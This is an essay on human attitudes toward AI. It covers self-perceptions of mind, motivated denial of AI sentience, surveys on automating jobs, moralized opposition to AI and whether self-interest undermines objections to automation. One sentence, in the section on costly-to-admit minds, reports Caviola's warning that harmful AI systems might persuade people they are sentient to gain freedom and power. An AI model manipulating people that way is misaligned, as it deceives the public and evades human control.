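In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found that after seeing examples of what language models can do, participants rated their own minds more highly but considered the attributes of mind less unique to humans.

In a summary with the same title as the paper, the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes an online survey of 133 people with an average age of 40. They answered questions about the capacity to act and to feel, read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions, and then answered the original questions again. Their self-ratings rose, which pilyoung interprets as a possible protective mechanism that lets people play down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves. But people may just rate themselves a little higher the second time they answer, and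 a before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule this out.

The other result is hard to explain as self-protection. Someone who wanted to keep humans special would be unlikely to respond to ChatGPT by saying that human minds are less unique, but someone who was simply learning might. People also made this concession about the capacity to feel, which is surprising. Answering difficult questions is poor evidence of feeling, so people can overreact even when it does nothing for their pride.

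The result is also consistent with the failure of Santoro and Monin's prediction. People seem willing to admit that machines have an ability and still consider it essential to being human, just as they might consider eyesight essential to an eagle without thinking that only eagles can see.

All these experiments measured reactions within a few minutes of reading a text or watching a video. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* studies how prolonged use of AI changes the way people perceive other humans and what they expect from them. Little is known about this, according to the project. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may stop comparing herself with it, or may start to expect faster replies from her friends.

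### Denying a mind that would be costly to admit

Besides pride, people could have a practical motive to deny that machines have minds. If a machine could suffer, its owner might have to treat it well, and that could be expensive.

Research on meat eating offers a way to test this. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian and colleagues found that people attribute fewer mental capacities to animals they consider suitable to eat. This alone proves little, since people might choose to eat animals they already believe have simpler minds. But the researchers also found that meat eaters attributed fewer mental capacities to a cow or a sheep when reminded that it would be killed for food. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards were more likely to deny that the animals had these capacities, and this denial reduced their discomfort.

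A cow's mental capacities don't depend on what a participant is about to eat, so the difference between the groups reveals a motive even if we don't know how much cows can think or feel. Some of the participants who denied the animal a rich mental life might still have been right.

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, proposes that something similar could happen with AI. If acknowledging AI sentience, the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering, had high economic costs, policymakers, developers and consumers would have an incentive not to acknowledge it. For example, if people believed an AI was sentient, they might regard running it without rest as exploitation, and new rules could restrict its use in fields such as healthcare. Caviola also compares the issue with the slow recognition of animal rights, and suggests that economic incentives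 could help public scepticism about AI sentience persist.

He offers this as a hypothesis, and there still seems to be no published experiment that tests it directly. An experiment could give two groups the same description of an AI system, then tell one group that a new law would make them pay more for any system that experts judged sentient, and the other that the law would cost them nothing. If the first group saw less evidence of sentience in the system, it would be responding as the meat eaters did.

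Even a positive result would not settle whether the sceptics are wrong. Much of what people know about cows supports the belief that they feel pain, but experts disagree about what would count as evidence of feeling in a machine. Many people who would lose nothing by accepting that a chatbot has an inner life also doubt that it does, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

Incentives can also favour believing in machine minds. Caviola expects that people may form strong emotional bonds with AI companions, and someone who relies on a companion for comfort has a motive to believe it cares about her. He also warns that AI systems with harmful aims could persuade people that they are sentient to gain more freedom and power. An experiment on motivated denial should therefore include people who want a companion to have feelings, since they may be as biased as those who want cheap labour.

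Some people object to replacement because they think machine successors would have no experiences, so a future without humans would be empty. If people tend to deny that machines have minds when it is convenient, some may hold this objection for a bad reason, but if they are right, the loss would be just as great whatever their motive.

### What people learned from chess

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Many people had thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play at that level. Deep Blue did it by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could not even hold a conversation. Its win showed that a machine could play excellent chess without general intelligence, so people who then stopped using chess as a test of intelligence were responding to evidence.

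Critics who use "AI effect" in the older sense see this as moving the goalposts. But people who propose a test can be wrong about what it measures, and seeing what passes it may be the best way to find out. A teacher who discovers that students can get full marks by memorizing last year's answers should change the exam, even if their success also annoys her.

People who revise a criterion because they have learned something can cite a fact about how the machine works. Deep Blue, for example, relied on enormous search and could only play chess. Someone who hears that a program has proved a theorem and says it can't be real mathematics, before finding out how the program did it, is not relying on any such fact. An old reason may also not apply to a new machine. "It can do nothing else" was a good reason to deny that Deep Blue had general intelligence, but it doesn't apply to a single program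 that translates novels, writes software and plays games.

A person's reason for discounting a machine should also apply to humans wherever the facts are the same. Human grandmasters cannot examine 200 million positions a second as Deep Blue did, so they must be doing something else, and a person can consistently admire their intelligence while denying Deep Blue's. Monin's complaint about the phrase "just mimicry" concerns a reason that may apply to both humans and machines. If learning by imitation disqualifies a program, a critic has to explain why it doesn't disqualify a student who learned to write by copying the style of her favourite authors. The critic might answer that the student can explain her choices or write about something none of those authors had seen, and a machine can be tested for both abilities.

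It also matters when people change the criterion and what they replace it with. Suppose the translator says that software will never handle puns, and then it does. If she replies that puns were a poor test because the program had found each of them in a published translation, she can check that with new puns. If she replies that translation was always about the translator's soul, and names nothing a program could do to change her mind, she will never have to revise her new criterion. She may still be right about souls, but the program's success gave her no evidence for that view.

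With groups, researchers could separate learning from defence by using Yam and colleagues' self-affirmation exercise to change how threatened people feel without giving them any information about machines. If people emphasize love and morality to protect their sense of worth, writing about their own values before they read an article about AI should weaken Santoro and Monin's effect. If they are drawing conclusions from the article, the exercise should make little difference. It would have to avoid values such as friendship and humour, because writing about these could by itself raise the ratings participants later give to relationships and a sense of humour.

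## Do objections disappear when the machine is better?

Turing expected some critics of thinking machines to reject any criterion for success. Researchers can look for such critics by asking people to imagine a machine that already does a job better than humans do. An objection is performance-based if it would lapse once the machine did the job well enough, and principle-based if it would remain regardless. A passenger who avoids driverless taxis because they brake too late has a performance-based objection. A widow who wants a person to conduct her husband's funeral probably has a principle-based one, since no improvement would make the machine human.

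### Asking about the same job twice

Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults which occupations AI should take over, and published the results in *Performance or Principle*, a Harvard Business School working paper from October 2025. Each participant rated ten occupations from a list of 940, so each occupation received about 25 ratings.

Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) describe the two-step question in *Morally Repugnant AI?*. Participants read a standard description of a job and said whether AI, given its current abilities, should help workers with their core tasks or take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans in the job "at a much lower cost". Friis and Riley counted an occupation as having public support for automation if most of the people who rated it were in favour.

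A majority supported automation in 30.0% of occupations with AI as it was then, and in 58.3% with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude in their abstract, which the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces, that resistance in most occupations comes from concerns about performance that fade as AI improves.

About 94% of participants favoured using current AI to help human workers, and nearly 96% favoured using more advanced AI to do so, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), in the SUFE Academic Newsletter.

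Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. In one, the job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI becomes. In another, the participant would feel betrayed on finding out that AI was doing the job. These were the highest and lowest average scores:

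| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

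Friis and Riley called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4, and morally ambivalent if the interval included 4. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 113, counted as repugnant to automate.

### How much of the resistance gives way

At first, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When participants imagined better and cheaper AI, that share fell to 42%. By this count, 60% of the resistance remained.

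This doesn't fit the claim that most resistance depends on performance. The 58% figure overstates the support for this claim because it includes the 30% of occupations that most raters were already willing to automate. A notice about the study from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre, goes further and attributes resistance to doubts about feasibility, not to ethical objections about devaluing human labour. The survey doesn't support such a sharp contrast.

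The claim still fails if we set aside the small share of repugnant occupations. Even if all of them are among the 42% without majority support, another 30% of all occupations remain. For those, at least half of the raters declined to support automation by better and cheaper AI, although the raters as a whole did not clearly find it repugnant.

However, the arithmetic counts occupations rather than people, so it can misstate how many people changed their minds. If support for automating bakeries rose from 10% to 45%, more than a third of the raters would have changed their minds, but the occupation would still count as resistant. A rise from 48% to 52% would count as a complete conversion. Measuring how much resistance depends on performance would require counting the individual opponents who changed their answers.

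The classification of any single occupation is also uncertain. If 55% of all Americans would automate a job, there is still roughly a 30% chance that fewer than half of 25 randomly chosen raters would. Small groups also widen the confidence intervals for repugnance, so some occupations may count as ambivalent only because too few people rated them. These errors partly cancel out across 940 occupations, so the totals are more reliable than the classification of a single occupation, such as bakers.

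### What could explain the rest

Some participants may not have believed the scenario. The researchers told them that AI outperformed humans in core tasks, but a person thinking about nuclear reactors may care most about how AI would handle an emergency that nobody has seen before. SUFE Academic Newsletter lists reactor operators among the jobs for which technical progress was not enough to win support for automation. People who still objected to automating that job could have been objecting to AI's performance, even though the question was designed to rule out such objections.

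Other participants may have been thinking about the workers. A machine that bakes better and costs less won't reassure someone who worries about bakers losing their wages, since it makes the bakers' position worse. Her objection is principle-based by the definition above, but the label is misleading, because she may have no view about who should make bread and might be satisfied if the bakers got a generous pension. The outsiders in Granulo and colleagues' job-loss experiments, who preferred that a firm replace its staff with other humans, may have had a similar concern.

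People also care how some things are made. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey in which people considered how they would feel if they learned that AI had made their favourite work of art without any human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. Poor quality can't explain why the 62% would like it less, because they already loved the work. But liking a work less because AI made it is very different from thinking it wrong for AI to make art.

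It is unclear what would make a machine a better athlete. Motorcycles are faster than sprinters, but nobody thinks they should compete in the 100 metres. People who want athletes to be human may mean only that a race between machines is a different event. They probably object to AI judges for a different reason. A defendant may want somebody who can answer for the sentence, and a more accurate program would not provide that.

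Protecting one's own job is a less likely explanation. The survey did not ask participants about their own occupations, and a person whose job was on the list had only about a 1% chance of being asked to rate it. Participants may still have feared that automation would reach them eventually, or disliked the idea of machines outdoing humans. Riley expects that people might become less comfortable once automation is happening and they have more at stake.

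Most of the workers who benefit from the resistance are not the people who expressed it. Friis and Riley found that the occupations that the public resists automating tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White and female workers. They warn that resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing gender inequality. We can infer little from this about participants' reasons. They may have thought that well-paid jobs require more judgement.

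People's acceptance of automation depends on more than how well a machine can do the job. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that people would automate the jobs of cashiers and conveyor operators before AI is ready, while for school psychologists and fraud examiners, AI is more capable than people want it to be.

People may also accept AI for some tasks in an occupation and reject it for others, which a single rating of the whole occupation doesn't show. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. Participants gave practical reasons, such as inaccurate outputs and missing local knowledge, and ethical ones, such as dishonesty and unfairness. Leanne (a pseudonym), an academic, accepted AI's help in finding the key points for a lecture but would not let it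 write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution".

### Opponents who would not change their minds

Friis and Riley asked how many jobs people would hand over to machines. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines whether anything would change the minds of people who oppose AI.

They first measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with well-studied moral opposition. Its use surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines show how journalists present a technology, and readers may feel differently.

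The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said they would remain opposed even if the application proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity). Most also said that a small amount is as wrong as a large amount (quantity insensitivity) and that the application is wrong everywhere (universalism).

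In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits when judging them. Chatbots, the fourth application it covered, seem to have been the exception. People may therefore object to one use of AI whatever its risks and benefits, but be open to changing their minds about another.

These results appear to contradict Friis and Riley, who found that a better machine often wins people over. This is partly because the studies asked about different things. Using machines as romantic companions or to make art raises questions about intimacy and authorship that replacing file clerks does not. The totals also have different denominators. If 44% of people oppose an application and just over half of those opponents are immovable, the immovable opponents make up a little more than 22% of the public. If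 only 6% oppose it, the immovable opponents may make up only about 3%.

The form of the question may also matter. Asking an opponent whether she would ever change her mind invites her to show resolve. Friis and Riley asked people to rate the same job twice, so a participant could change her mind without admitting it. But asking twice may have suggested that the researchers expected a different answer the second time.

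Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also examined how people's opinions about different uses of AI are related. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates whether a few underlying attitudes could produce the pattern in people's answers. A single factor explained the answers best, meaning that people who objected strongly to AI art also tended to object strongly to AI companions and legal tools. The researchers interpret this as a general moral feeling about AI rather than separate calculations of the risks and benefits of each use.

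A general feeling would produce a single factor, but so could a general reason. Someone who distrusts the companies that build AI, or thinks they had no right to train it on other people's writing, has the same reason to oppose all of these applications. Likewise, a vegetarian opposes eating beef, pork and chicken because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. The earlier version of the preprint concluded that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalizations, but a correlation between survey answers can't show which came first.

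The preprint's best evidence that these attitudes predict behavior comes from a later task. The researchers recontacted participants 75 and 573 days after the surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants whose moralization scores had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

People who give up a benefit because they oppose AI are not protecting their immediate material interests. They could be acting on principle, or they could be protecting their self-image, since someone who sees herself as doing her own work may find using AI embarrassing. The long interval makes it unlikely that participants invented their opposition to excuse what they did in the task, but it doesn't prove that moral conviction caused them to avoid AI. Unfamiliarity with the software could have contributed to both their opposition and their avoidance.

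### Gut feeling or principle?

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist and co-author of the preprint, thinks many opponents of AI are rationalizing gut feelings. He describes a colleague who refuses to use AI because it consumes too much water. When someone answers that point, the colleague complains about AI's factual errors, and when someone answers that too, he says the struggle of doing the work is what matters.

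In the survey, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI usually justified their opposition in practical terms, which offers some support for this reading. If someone says she opposes AI because of its water use, but also says she would oppose it if it did no harm, water use can't be her whole reason.

But an objection that doesn't change with the consequences could be either a gut feeling or a principle. Someone who thinks buying votes is wrong would tell a researcher that she'd still object if the practice proved safe and made voters richer. Her reason is that votes should not be for sale, so evidence about voters' income is irrelevant. She can explain this reason, apply it to other cases and defend it against critics.

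According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Skitka and colleagues describe moral convictions as attitudes that people experience as matters of objective right and wrong, valid beyond personal preference and especially important. This definition describes how someone holds a view and does not imply that she lacks reasons for it. She may have reached the view through ten years of study or a moment of disgust.

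Even the practical arguments may not be rationalizations. People often choose reasons they expect their listener to accept. Inzlicht's colleague may have cared most about the struggle from the beginning, but mentioned water first because he thought a scientist would take it more seriously. Or he may have had three reasons and believed each was sufficient. To show that he was rationalizing, Inzlicht would need to know whether he would have kept his conviction if all three had been refuted.

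Psychologists have looked for people in that position. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* summarizes Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments usually come from fast, emotional intuitions, and that reasoning comes later, like a lawyer defending a client. In the experiments behind this theory, people read stories about violations of sexual or dietary taboos, which the researchers had designed to be harmless. Many participants still judged the violations wrong and couldn't give clear reasons. Keeping a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it is known as moral dumbfounding.

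There are at least two problems with concluding that dumbfounded people have no reasons. They may doubt the researcher's claim that the act was harmless, or think it was reckless even if it ended well. They may also have a reason they can't put into words on the spot. Most native speakers of English can hear that "a red big house" is wrong, but few can state the rule.

Both problems also arise with AI. A participant who is told that AI companions have proved safe may doubt it because she remembers other products that experts once called safe. If the survey records only her final answer, researchers will mistake her doubt for consequence insensitivity. Someone else may sense that an AI companion is a bad substitute for a friend long before she can explain what friendship requires. The surveys don't show dumbfounding anyway, because the opponents gave reasons and nobody ruled out those reasons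 one by one.

Inzlicht's concern is still partly justified, because convictions that no consequence could change are hard to correct when they are wrong. Many people have condemned homosexuality regardless of its consequences, and evidence that it harms nobody did little to persuade them. An opponent of AI who rules out all evidence about consequences therefore needs a better defence of her principle than one who would accept AI after a successful trial.

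In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) asks whether it is reasonable to take a deontological stance toward AI, one that judges an action by whether it follows a moral rule or duty and not by its results. Inzlicht writes in his introduction to the essay that Oldemburgo de Mello agrees the stance could be reasonable, then asks whether it actually is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. This is a better question than whether opponents would change their minds, because answering it requires looking at the particular rule.

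Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that could separate some of these explanations. It would have about 1,500 American adults choose between human decision-makers and AI, either in courts or in weapons systems, as the AI's advantage grows from 1% to as much as 100%. Participants who chose humans at every level of advantage on every dimension would count as "never-switchers". The registration, last updated in May 2026, contains no results.

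Unlike the earlier surveys, the plan varies whether AI decides alone or a human can authorize or override each decision. Human oversight should make many people willing to switch if they reject AI judges because somebody has to answer for a verdict, but it should make less difference if they dislike any AI in a courtroom. The plan also includes a $100 donation to an organization that campaigns against such uses of AI. A participant could double the donation only by giving up a 75-cent bonus. The bonus is small, but the choice at least tests whether people who oppose these uses will give up any money to support their view.

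### Four combinations

Knowing whether an objection would still hold if the machine were better doesn't tell us whether the objection is self-protective or considered. An objection can be both, but clear examples of each show that either kind can be based on the machine's performance or on principle.

The radiologist's considered objection is that the software missed nine tumours out of a hundred. This objection is about performance, so it would no longer apply if the next version missed none in a large enough trial.

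Suppose someone opposes AI judges because she believes a person should be accountable for every prison sentence. Her objection is considered and based on principle. She can state her reason, and it would be just as strong for a citizen who will never work in a court or stand trial. Critics can test it by asking whether she also objects when an anonymous committee decides the sentence. She may be wrong, but showing that the AI makes fewer errors than human judges would not refute her objection.

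A session drummer's objection may be both based on principle and self-protective. For twenty years he has willingly worked on recordings with synthetic strings, which took work from violinists. When software begins to replace drummers, he starts to say that real music can only come from human hands. No improvement in the software would satisfy him, so a survey would put him in the same group as the opponent of AI judges. But he adopted the principle only when his own income was at risk, and he never applied it to the violinists.

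*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* gives a possible example of a self-protective objection about performance. People were less willing to let AI score their morals if they expected it to get them wrong. They expected this partly because they thought their moral profile was more unusual than it was, and believed that AI would be less accurate for unusual people. They may have overestimated their uniqueness because they were honestly mistaken about other people, or because they wanted to be special.

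If a woman objects to a program that scores people's morals because she wishes to be special, proof that the program is accurate may not settle the matter. On learning that it scored her correctly, she might accept the result, or she might decide that nobody should score morals at all. She would then be objecting on principle rather than to the program's performance, but still protecting her sense of being special.

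## Does a self-serving motive make an objection wrong?

When software began to take his work, the session drummer decided that real music can only come from human hands. Most people who know this will trust his opinion less, but his motive doesn't show that he is wrong. Anyone who argues "he only says so because he needs the money, so it isn't true" commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

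Ignoring the motive would also be a mistake. If fear for his income would have convinced the drummer whether or not he was right about music, his conviction gives nobody else a reason to agree with him. A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy by concluding only that a belief lacks support, not that it is false.

### How a debunking argument works

According to *On Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), a debunking argument can target any belief caused by an "off track" process, meaning one that doesn't track whether the belief is true.

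The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates this with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Suppose you discover that you believe it only because somebody slipped you the pill. Your belief is true, since Napoleon did lose, but you should no longer be confident in it, because after taking the pill you would have believed it even if he had won. You could regain your confidence by checking a history book.

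Applied to the radiologist who believes that diagnostic software is unsafe, the argument would run as follows:

1. Her wish to keep her salary caused her belief.
2. That wish would have led her to the same belief even if the software were safe.
3. Her belief therefore lacks support, unless she has reasons for it that don't depend on the wish.

A critic who points out only that her salary is at stake hasn't established the first step, since she may have reached her belief by reading the trial in which the software missed nine tumours. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives a simple example of a cause that is also a reason. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory helps to explain his belief and also supports it, so nobody could debunk the belief by pointing out that he holds it only because of what he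 remembers.

Even if the radiologist's wish did influence her, the facts may have influenced her too. Unlike the pill, which works whatever the facts are, a wish usually needs some support from them. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people keep a conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it, which the radiologist would have found much harder if the software had missed no tumours. Her salary may even have helped her find the truth, since someone whose job depends on the software's mistakes will probably look harder for them than the manager who bought it.

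A motive can also explain why we hear an objection without explaining why anybody believes it. A radiologists' union that wants to protect its members' salaries might choose as its spokesman a doctor who has criticized the software for years on the basis of his own research. The union's interest would explain why he is on television, but exposing it wouldn't debunk his belief, which comes from his research.

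### Wishes compared with other irrelevant influences

*Irrelevant Influences* discusses factors such as the community a person grew up in, which, like wishes, can affect their views on religion and politics without bearing on whether those views are true. A person may adopt the views they grew up with or reject them, as when someone is a staunch atheist because their parents were so religious.

The philosophers Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures treat motives as a special case of irrelevant influence. A wish is easier to allow for than an upbringing because we usually know which conclusion it favours. If the radiologist knows that she wants the software to fail, she can predict that any mistake she makes will probably be against it, and she can reread the favourable reports first.

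Philosophers disagree about whether learning of an irrelevant influence is ever enough reason to give up a belief. Almost everybody's moral and political beliefs have such influences, so a rule that required people to abandon all these beliefs would leave them with very few. People who discover such an influence can re-examine their reasons before deciding whether to keep the belief. A radiologist who does this may find that the trial supports her belief as well as she thought.

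### Debunking beliefs about what matters

Someone might try to debunk the wish for humans to survive or stay in control by saying that we evolved this wish because it helped our ancestors reproduce. This argument is harder to make than the one about the radiologist, because it concerns what is good rather than what a program can do.

Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that these arguments presuppose objectivism about values, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. A process can fail to track the truth about values only if there is such a truth. If human survival is valuable only because people care about it, evolution may explain why they care, but it can't have made them mistaken about its value.

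Kahane also argues that using evolution to undermine selected moral beliefs is incompatible with the broader argument that evolution threatens all of them. In *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), he makes a similar criticism of the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines moral views that give extra weight to one's own interests or one's own people, but not universal benevolence. Kahane replies that if their argument succeeds, we must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

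Aversion to suffering is at least as likely to be an evolved instinct as attachment to humanity is. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the attachment because it evolved but recommends machine successors because they would suffer less. They could still argue that human survival matters less than people think, but they would need a reason other than the origin of that attachment.

### What an interested person's word is worth

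Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that we often reject what people tell us on the grounds that they are biased. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a motive should reduce our trust.

A hospital director hears that the new software is less safe than his radiologists. He knows nothing about it, so he gives this objection a probability of 0.5. He thinks that the radiologist, whose salary is at stake, would object with probability 0.9 if the objection were sound, and with probability 0.8 if it were not. When she does object, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the objection is sound:

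(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Her retired colleague has nothing at stake. The director thinks that he would object with probability 0.7 if the objection were sound and 0.2 if it were not. If he objects, the probability rises much further:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

The same numbers show what the director should conclude if either of them examines the software and raises no objection.

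| | Probability after an objection | Probability after no objection |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with a salary at stake | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Retired colleague | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The radiologist's objection raises the probability by only three percentage points, because she would probably have objected anyway. If she doesn't object, the probability falls by 17 points. The director therefore learns more from her when she goes against her own interest.

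Her objection is weak evidence that she is right, but it is still evidence. Even if she were certain to object whatever the software was like, the probability that she is right would stay at 0.5. It would fall below 0.5 only if she were more likely to object when the objection was unsound, and wanting to protect her salary wouldn't normally have that effect. A director who takes her motive for criticizing the software as proof that it is safe is treating weak evidence against the software as evidence for it.

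Weak evidence can also add up. If ten radiologists with the same probabilities judged the software independently and all objected, the probability would rise to about 0.76, almost as high as after one objection from the retired colleague. But radiologists at the same hospital share an interest and talk to each other, so the tenth objection would add much less than the first.

All of this concerns the mere fact that someone objects. If the radiologist hands over the trial report, the director can count the missed tumours himself, and her salary has no effect on the number. Her motive is still a reason for him to look for what she may have left out, such as how many tumours the hospital's radiologists missed in the same scans. If they missed fourteen, the trial supports the software. He should also discount any claim he can't check, such as her memory of how often the software failed on night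 shifts, because he has only her word for it.

### When self-interest is the reason

In the calculation, the radiologist's salary could have led her to misjudge the software. But she might also object that the hospital encouraged her to spend fifteen years learning a skill, and that its plan will now take away her livelihood. Her salary is relevant to this objection because it directly affects whether the plan harms her.

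The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes complaints like the radiologist's central to morality. On his view, a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. To decide whether a hospital may replace its staff without notice or compensation, we would ask how a principle allowing this would burden each person, and whether someone could reasonably reject it. The radiologist can cite her own loss without pretending to speak only for patients or showing that the plan does more harm than good overall.

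Her complaint is also a considered objection. The retired colleague can see that the plan harms her, just as a witness who lost nothing in a theft can see that the victim has a complaint.

The radiologist's complaint doesn't give her a veto. If the software finds tumours that humans miss, a patient could reasonably reject a principle that kept it out of use to protect salaries, since the patient could lose more than the radiologist would. The hospital might answer both complaints by using the software and paying for her retraining or early retirement.

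Mechanical looms made cloth cheaper for millions of people, each of whom gained much less than a ruined weaver lost. If we compare complaints one by one and count only the largest, small benefits to any number of people could never justify putting one weaver out of work. Most people would find that rule too strict, although many would agree that the buyers of cheap cloth owe the weaver something.

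Complaints also fit some of the four losses better than others. People have an obvious complaint against being killed, and a strong one against losing control of their future through a decision they weren't consulted on. It is less clear that anyone has a complaint about losing standing. A chess player who loses to a better player may be miserable, but the winner hasn't wronged her. If humanity dwindled because people freely chose to have fewer children, there might be nobody with a complaint, since people who never exist can't make one. Someone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss needs a different argument.

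### What the Luddites wanted

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Their grievances were more specific than the dislike of new technology that "Luddite" now implies. Many of those in Nottinghamshire were knitters who earned their living on stocking frames, a kind of machine that had existed for more than two centuries. They accused certain employers of cutting their pay, hiring people who hadn't served an apprenticeship, and selling shoddy stockings made from pieces of cut cloth.

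The historian Eric Hobsbawm interpreted machine breaking as a form of bargaining over wages and conditions. Unions were illegal at the time, but workers who couldn't openly organize a strike could still threaten an employer's property. On this reading, the knitters' attacks are little evidence of whether they disliked machines. They were protecting their income, and they had a case that others could assess, because anyone could find out what an employer paid and a customer could judge the stockings by wearing them.

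A common reply to the Luddites is that mechanization eventually created more work than it destroyed. This is a good answer to someone who predicts permanent mass unemployment, but it doesn't answer a knitter whose pay had fallen in 1811. Wages earned two generations later couldn't feed his family, and his complaint was about who should bear the cost of a change that benefited other people.

The bargaining explanation fits some Luddites better than others. In Yorkshire, croppers finished woollen cloth by hand with heavy shears, and they attacked machines that could do this skilled work instead. Better pay could have ended a dispute between a knitter and his employer, but a cropper could hardly bargain over wages with an owner who no longer needed him. The cropper's position was closer than the knitter's to that of a translator whose agency switches to software.

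The Luddites had a legitimate complaint, but it did not justify everything they did. In 1812, Luddites in Yorkshire shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death the same year, but this did not show that the knitters' complaints about wages were mistaken.

### People overestimate self-interest in others

An accusation of self-interest may be false even when it would matter if true. In 1998, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published evidence that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others.

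*Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, gives figures from a 1998 study about donating blood. Of the participants, 63% said they would give blood for free, and 73% said they would for $15. They estimated that only 32% of their peers would give blood for free, but that 62% would for $15. They therefore expected the money to add 30 percentage points, but it added only ten, and that ten-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

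Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of Miller and Ratner's studies with 800 participants in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, participants overestimated the effect of payment on willingness to give blood by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking policy, by about 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other.

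The blood study has a weakness, because it measured what people said they would do. Only about 3% of people donate, according to the Experimental History essay, so participants may have been too generous about themselves as well as too cynical about others. The smoking study is less open to this criticism because it concerned opinions rather than intentions, and it is also closer to the debate over automation. If people misjudge how much smokers' views on a smoking ban depend on their habit, they may also misjudge how much translators' views on translation software depend on their income.

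None of this shows that self-interest has little effect. ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* argues that it matters in politics, and that the usual distinction between self-interest and group interest is something of an illusion. If self-interest includes group interest, the radiologist's brother is acting out of self-interest when he defends the standing of humans, even though he has no money at stake. But the broader the definition, the less an accusation of self-interest tells us. Someone who defends patients' interests could also be accused of it if she might one day be a patient herself.

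Expecting selfishness can also make people look more selfish than they are. In *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, Ylikoski (2022) discusses Miller's theory that people believe self-interest is, and should be, a powerful motive. Others tend to suspect that an unselfish explanation hides something, but to accept a selfish one as honest because nobody seems to have a reason to invent it. People may therefore present unselfish behaviour as selfish to avoid suspicion. A radiologist who worries mainly about her patients might tell colleagues that she has a mortgage to pay.

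Ylikoski also describes research by Ratner and Miller suggesting that people feel they have no business taking a public position on an issue unless they have a stake in it. If people who do have a stake are dismissed as biased, nobody is left to object to automation. A lorry driver who opposes driverless lorries can be accused of protecting his job, while a teacher who opposes them may be told it's none of her business.

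### The bias blind spot

People also recognize bias in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students. One was letting personal interest influence judgements about the greater good. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 to 9. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

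Stanford students might have had some reason to think they reasoned better than most people. But another group of students rated themselves less biased than their own classmates, putting their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85. Similarly, 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport rated themselves less biased than their fellow travellers. Yet people in these studies admitted to procrastinating and fearing public speaking at least as much as their peers, presumably because they notice these things in themselves.

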